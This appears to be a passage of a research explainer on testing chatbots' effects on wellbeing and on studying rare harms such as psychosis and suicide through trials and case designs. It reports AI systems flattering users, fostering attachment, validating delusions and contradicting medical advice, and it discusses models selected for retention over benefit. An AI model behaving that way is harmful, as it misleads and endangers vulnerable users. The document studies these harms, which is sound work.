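Experiments on existing users can miss effects that occurred earlier. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2026) describes a trial that randomly offered access to Mindsurf, a mental health app with an AI chatbot, among 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild distress. Over six months, the offer improved mental health by about 0.3 SD. Active use fell from 82 percent in the first week to 22 percent at three months. Extending access after that point raised use but brought no further benefit. A company that tested only the extension could have concluded that its app had no effect, because most of the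 benefit had already occurred.

### Warmer and more agreeable models

Researchers have run trials on paid volunteers that are much like A/B tests. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the same model, which they made by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, called a steering vector. The coldest version was formal and avoided relationships, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a bond. The team also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

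After a month, people with the warmer versions had the same average emotional health as people with the colder ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD better, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect over a month unlikely. But people with the warmer versions had become more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interest in future AI companionship.

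Everyone had a chatbot, as in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, so this comparison can't show whether having one was good for them. The comparison between topics has the same problem. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD), but this could be because the emotional conversations did harm or because the political ones did good.

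To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional-conversation group did about as well as these people, and the politics group did 0.09 SD better, which suggests that the emotional-conversation group missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. This evidence is weaker because the study did not randomise who talked to the chatbot once and who talked to it for a month. The published interval for the 0.09 SD difference, from 0.08 to 0.25, is also far from centred on it, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

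Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. This was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, but they were closer to preferring the AI to friends and family as a source of personal advice. The sycophantic version had no significant effect on two of the main outcomes, how well people felt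 others understood them and their intellectual humility.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so they can attribute the difference between them to flattery. In an earlier experiment on sycophancy, Tappin notes, researchers told the non-sycophantic model to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A difference between those two models could come from the flattery, the condemnation or both. Ibrahim and colleagues also had a no-AI group, but it answered only the first and last surveys, so it couldn't provide the same week-by-week comparison. They chose topics where flattery might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

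### A stranger, a journal or nothing

De Freitas and colleagues also randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on different activities. The last column of the table shows how the chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on the activity it is compared with.

| Activity | Before | After | Change | Effect of chatbot relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | – |
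| Talking to a stranger online | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.4 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

The chatbot looks very helpful compared with sitting alone and no better than a stranger. But the analysis included only 37 to 58 people in each of these groups. The advantage over YouTube has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points better to 7 points worse than a stranger. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, which may be partly why the groups started at such different levels. The results held when they included those people.

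These scores come from just after the activity. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported their loneliness. Just after chatting, people were about 5 points less lonely than the controls. Before their daily chats, however, their loneliness scores averaged 36.6, about the same as the controls, so there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day.

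Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) looked for a more lasting effect. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another new student, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a person and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups, 404 Media reported in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in the journal, but were no less lonely by the end of the two weeks.

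This fits the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues if chatbots improve how people feel for a few hours but not how connected they are to others. The human partners also differed, since a fellow student could become a friend but a stranger on the internet was gone after 15 minutes. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

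With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, or 0.3 after adjusting for starting scores. Sam might have had a smaller benefit that the trial missed. Most students also weren't very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the wellbeing chatbot app Flourish straight away or to join a waiting list, and surveyed them over six weeks. The students with the app ended up with more positive emotions (by 0.33 SD) than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

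Loneliness fell in both the app group and the control group, probably because students were making friends, so a before-and-after comparison of app users alone would have given the app too much credit. That comparison would also have missed the app's benefit on a scale of flourishing, which covers things like meaning and relationships, because app users' scores stayed level while the control group's fell slightly.

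But a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether the chatbot itself helped. Flourish also suggests activities such as complimenting someone, and a printed list of the same suggestions might have worked just as well. Students given a wellbeing app may also have expected to feel better. The significant effects on the main measures had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing about a dozen outcomes. Still, about half of the outcomes were significant, more than chance alone would usually produce.

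### Who answers the survey

Developers can randomise millions of users but can't make them answer a survey, and the comparison can be biased even when both groups respond at the same rate. Suppose half the users in each group score 60 for loneliness and half score 40, and switching one group to a new model changes nobody's score. In the group with the old model, 5 percent of the lonelier users and 5 percent of the others answer. The new model makes lonelier users feel closer to the product, so 6 percent of them answer, compared with 4 percent of the others. The response rate is 5 percent in both groups, but the average score among those who answer is 50 with the old model and 52 with the new one. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the new model appears to raise loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations when it had no effect.

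It is safer to recruit a survey panel first and randomise only its members. People who never answer surveys are then excluded before the new model can affect who responds. Panel members may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone, but the two groups will start out alike. Some members will still drop out, as they did in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The developer can compare the earlier scores of those who remain in each group, and offer a random sample of the dropouts more money to answer.

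### Engagement and short tests

Engagement can be a misleading substitute for wellbeing, but companies may be tempted to use it because they can measure it without surveying users. OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025 after an A/B test based on ratings and usage gave good results, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B test looks good, and it has promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

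*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing models through such tests will favour those that keep people coming back, whether or not the models help them. The trials above give some reason to worry about this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. But in the three-week trial, that style left people less satisfied with their social contact than the neutral one did.

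Short tests make the problem worse. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. A one-day A/B test would have greatly overstated how much more engaging people would find the warmer models a month later, and it would not have measured their health.

Engagement could still be a useful substitute for measuring wellbeing if a developer showed, across a set of past A/B tests that measured both, that versions which raised engagement also tended to improve wellbeing. Showing that more engaged users are happier isn't enough, because that is another comparison of heavy and light users.

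### Consent and control of the results

People in the trials above agreed to take part, but users in a company's A/B test may have agreed only to its terms of service. In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues published an experiment in which Facebook had shown 689,003 people fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week, to test whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had not asked the participants for consent, and the journal published an expression of concern.

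Defenders of such experiments reply that a company can change its product for everyone without asking, and learns less if it does. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The objection to randomising seems weak if the developer would release either version and doesn't know which is better, but it is much stronger if the developer has good reason to think one version is harmful. Keeping a random group of users on the sycophantic GPT-4o for three more months would have been informative, but hard to justify once OpenAI had recognised the risks.

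For the same reason, a holdout group should still get safety fixes, such as better responses to suicidal users. Small changes to a chatbot can also affect users' lives outside the chat. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes later reported following its advice about their health, careers and relationships.

A developer can ask users to join a panel whose members may get different versions of the chatbot without being told which. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, but the comparison within the panel remains fair. The panel needs an independent ethics review and a rule for stopping a test early if one group starts to do badly.

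Well-run experiments can still mislead the public if a company publishes only the results it likes. If it tests 20 updates that make no difference, on average one will show a statistically significant effect by chance. In Cachia and colleagues' test of Flourish, two of the researchers work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it, so readers have reason to be cautious. But the team registered its hypotheses in advance and released its data and code, and researchers with no stake in the company recruited the students and collected the data. A large developer could go further by publicly listing every wellbeing experiment before it starts and having outside researchers analyse the answers.

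## How can rare and severe harms be studied?

Some of the most serious worries about chatbots concern rare events, such as a psychotic episode or a suicide, which an average can hide completely. If a chatbot makes 99 percent of its users 0.01 SD less lonely and the other 1 percent 0.99 SD lonelier, the average effect is zero. Even a catastrophic change of 3 SD in one user out of 10,000 would move the average by only 0.0003 SD. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting that would take about 180 million people per group.

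### Why ordinary trials are too small

Researchers can count the events themselves instead of averaging a score, but they still need enormous groups. Suppose one group has 24 events and an equally large group has 48. Chance gives the difference between them a standard error of about √(24 + 48), or 8.5, so the gap of 24 is about 2.8 standard errors, which is what a trial needs for 80 percent power. To detect a doubling, each group therefore has to be large enough for about 24 events to occur at the normal rate:

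person-years per group ≈ 24 / yearly rate

A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| Yearly rate without the chatbot | Person-years per group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 14.2 in 100,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

The middle row is the 2022 US suicide rate from *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* Detecting a 20% increase instead of a doubling would take about 18 times as many person-years.

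The 28-day trial of personal conversations, one of the largest chatbot trials so far, included 12,365 people, or about 950 person-years. At the US suicide rate, we would expect one suicide in every seven trials of that size. Trials also tend to leave out the people at greatest risk. Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021) note in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour* that antidepressant trials routinely exclude people who have been suicidal.

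A developer could randomly assign millions of users to different models, but it wouldn't see most of the outcomes. In its records, a user who has died looks the same as one who lost interest and stopped using the chatbot. To find out what happened, it would have to link its users to hospital and death records, which few people have agreed to.

### Starting from the people who were harmed

Drug safety researchers often start with people who have had the event and look back at what those people were exposed to. In a case-control study, they also choose controls, who come from the same population but have not had the event.

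Suppose researchers find 170 people in hospital with a first psychotic episode (the cases) and 170 similar people without one (the controls). In the month before, 57 of the cases used a chatbot heavily, compared with 34 of the controls. The odds of heavy use are 57/113 among cases and 34/136 among controls, so the odds ratio is about 2. For a rare event, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users were about twice as likely to have an episode. A study of this size can reliably detect a doubling of risk however rare the event is, because the researchers don't have to follow the many people who never have an episode.

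In a case-control study, the cases must be typical of all cases, the controls must represent the population the cases came from, and researchers must measure chatbot use the same way in both. The last condition is hard to meet in interviews, because a family looking for an explanation will probably remember more about a relative's chatbot use than a control's family would. Chat logs would be more reliable. But the two groups may also differ in loneliness or earlier illness, which could explain the result, as in any comparison of heavy and light users.

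A case-crossover study avoids this by comparing each person with themselves. Suppose researchers take 200 people hospitalized with mania and check whether each one used a chatbot for more than three hours on the day before admission, and on the same weekday four weeks earlier. Thirty did so only on the day before admission, and 10 only on the earlier day. The other 160 did so on both days or on neither, so they don't affect the odds ratio, which is 30/10, or 3.

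Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, explain that this design is misleading if exposure is becoming more common, as chatbot use is. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the trend in people who did not have the event. If 15 of those people chatted for hours only on the later day and 12 only on the earlier one, the trend alone produces an odds ratio of 15/12, or 1.25. Dividing the original odds ratio of 3 by 1.25 gives a corrected estimate of 2.4.

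### A worked self-controlled case series

The self-controlled case series also compares people with themselves, but it starts from the periods of exposure and counts events inside and outside them. Farrington introduced the method in 1995, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, and it was first used to study vaccine risks.

Suppose 60 people each had one psychotic episode during the same 360 days, and each spent 60 of those days using a chatbot heavily and 300 using it little or not at all.

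| | Person-days | Episodes | Episodes per 1,000 person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 3,600 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Little or no use | 18,000 | 40 | 2.2 |

The rate ratio is 5.6/2.2, or about 2.5. Heavy use took up a sixth of the time, so if it made no difference, we would expect about 10 of the 60 episodes to fall within it, but 20 did. Genes, childhood and lasting traits such as shyness can't explain the excess, because they are the same in both rows.

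The ratio doesn't show how dangerous heavy use is in absolute terms. At the lower rate, 8 episodes would have occurred during heavy use, so 12 were extra. If these 60 people were all the cases among 12,000 heavy users, the extra risk was 1 in 1,000. If they were all the cases among 12 million, it was 1 in a million. Both within-person designs estimate only a short-term effect. They help explain why a person had an episode in March rather than January, but not why that person had one and another didn't.

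Bots and colleagues also require the exposure, or at least its effect, to be temporary and the event to begin abruptly on a known date. For a case series, the event must also be rare or able to recur independently, and it must not change later exposure or cut the observation short. Suicide ends the observation, so a case-crossover study, which uses only data from before the event, suits it better.

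A hospital stay can break the rule that the event must not affect later exposure, for instance if the patient's family then persuades them to give up the chatbot. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* explains that the estimated risk is too high if an event makes later exposure less likely, and too low if it makes later exposure more likely.

### People who never stop chatting

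A case-crossover study compares each person's exposure just before an episode with their exposure on an earlier date. Many people use a chatbot every day, so they have no unexposed days to compare, and leaving them out can make a harmless product look dangerous. If everyone who starts using a chatbot continues, the only people whose exposure differs between the two dates are those who started between them. All of them were users just before their episode and non-users earlier, so every case that affects the result is counted as evidence of harm.

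The statistical analysis can add a separate error. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days in a row and whose true rate ratio was 4.0. The standard analysis gave odds ratios of up to 7.8. The older Mantel-Haenszel method removed this error.

Researchers could instead define exposure as a burst of unusually heavy use, which even daily users have from time to time. But a burst may be a symptom of illness rather than its cause. For example, someone who chats until dawn may already be manic, since mania keeps people awake and talkative.

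The start of the illness is also hard to date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If a delusion takes hold on 1 March and the person goes into hospital on 29 March, a study of the week before admission would examine only conversations from after the illness began.

### When the crisis comes first

People may turn to a chatbot because something is already going wrong. Their use then precedes the recorded event without causing it, which is a form of reverse causation. Comparing each person with themselves at other times doesn't solve this problem, because it only controls for traits that stay the same, and a crisis develops over time.

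Lagerberg and colleagues followed 538,577 people in Sweden who started taking SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, and compared each person's risk of attempting or dying by suicide at different times.

| Month after starting, compared with | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| The same people a year before starting | 4.47 |
| The same people in the month before starting | 0.62 |

The drugs look very dangerous in the first row and protective in the second. The risk was highest in the month before people started, at 7.35 times its level a year earlier, presumably because a crisis had led them to seek treatment. Many of them were probably not yet depressed a year before starting, and the comparison with the month before may reflect regression to the mean. Lagerberg and colleagues conclude that SSRIs don't appear to raise the risk and may reduce it, but neither row isolates the drugs' effect. Researchers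 studying people who begin confiding in a chatbot would have to choose between the same two poor comparisons.

Looking at the period just before exposure can at least reveal whether the risk was already raised. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), came under suspicion partly because doctors had reported psychotic symptoms in children who took it. Man, Coghill and colleagues (2016) checked this with a self-controlled case series in Hong Kong, *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations*. Among 20,586 young patients, 103 had a first psychotic event, and the team had calculated that 76 would be enough to detect a doubling of the risk. The rate while taking the drug was 1.02 times the normal rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 1.97. In the 90 days before the first prescription, it was 4.64 times normal.

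The drug could not have caused events that happened before patients started taking it. Man and colleagues suggest that the same troubles led to both the psychotic events and the visit to the psychiatrist who prescribed the drug. The interval is still consistent with a substantial increase in risk, but most of the suspicious pattern was present before treatment.

A chatbot study could look for the same pattern in the weeks before heavy use began. It could also use what Bots and colleagues call an active comparator, another exposure that the same crisis would affect. Suppose the odds ratio for long late-night chatbot sessions before a manic episode is 3, and the odds ratio for long late-night web searching is 2.5. Sleeplessness then probably explains most of the chatbot odds ratio, and the chatbot's effect relative to searching is about 3/2.5, or 1.2.

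### Reports from families and psychiatric records

No published chatbot study seems to use any of these three designs. The existing evidence is a growing number of cases. Many concern "AI psychosis", which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. Most of these patients have delusions (fixed false beliefs) but not hallucinations.

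*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. People described harm to themselves in 95 reports and harm to someone they knew in the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide.

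Nobody verified the reports, and they came only from people who already believed a chatbot had done harm. The clinicians often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion (their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious or alive, which may partly explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme. More than half of those who wrote about themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis, so some may have been getting worse before the chatbot had any effect.

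When people gave a date for the harm, it had usually begun between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April, but they say growing use could also explain the pattern. The survey opened that August, so recent events would have been overrepresented anyway. The team presents its findings as a preliminary signal, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what causes it.

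Psychiatric records at least cover a defined group of patients. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the team classified 28 as having AI psychosis. In 64 percent of these cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have set off new ones.

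Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, which makes them a useful comparison. Among the patients with AI psychosis, 61 percent were in their first episode, compared with 29 percent of the others. One of the researchers argues that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But first episodes usually occur in young people, who also use chatbots more, so age could account for some of the difference.

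Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period made up about 57 percent of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o's sycophancy caused the harm, but chatbots also became more popular over the same period, and psychiatrists began to ask patients about them.

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched Danish patient records and found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Only 0.2 percent of the patients whose records were searched had a note mentioning a chatbot, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, found no validated questions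 that psychiatrists could use to screen for chatbot use.

Neither study can therefore provide a rate of harm among chatbot users. The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013 percent of everyone treated there, but that isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because many of the other patients never used one, some cases went unrecorded, and people who never sought treatment aren't counted. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania can't provide the rate either, because they don't show what caused those signs.

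### What a case report can establish

A detailed case can show that a mechanism is plausible. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A developer doesn't need to know how often this happens before trying to prevent it.

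In one case, drugs had brought on the patient's mania, and we can't know from the case what would have happened to him without the chatbot. *Case Report* (2026) describes a 17-year-old with ADHD and depression with psychotic features who attempted suicide after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may have made things worse in both cases, but both patients had other serious risk factors.

Case reports have sometimes been enough to identify a danger. In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, to severe limb defects in babies. Those defects were otherwise so rare that a cluster of them among mothers who had taken the same drug was very unlikely to be a coincidence. Suicide and psychosis are far more common, and so is chatbot use. At the US suicide rate, about 142,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them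 would have used one in their last week.

The number of published cases doesn't show how common a harm is, because it depends on what journalists and doctors notice. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles that described only 36 different cases. Researchers also can't estimate an average effect from cases of harm alone, because case reports leave out the suicides that chatbots helped to prevent.

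Psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Because messages are dated, the researchers could check whether a delusion appeared in a patient's messages before the chatbot first encouraged it, and whether heavy use began before or after the first signs of illness. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many similar people used chatbots as heavily and stayed well.
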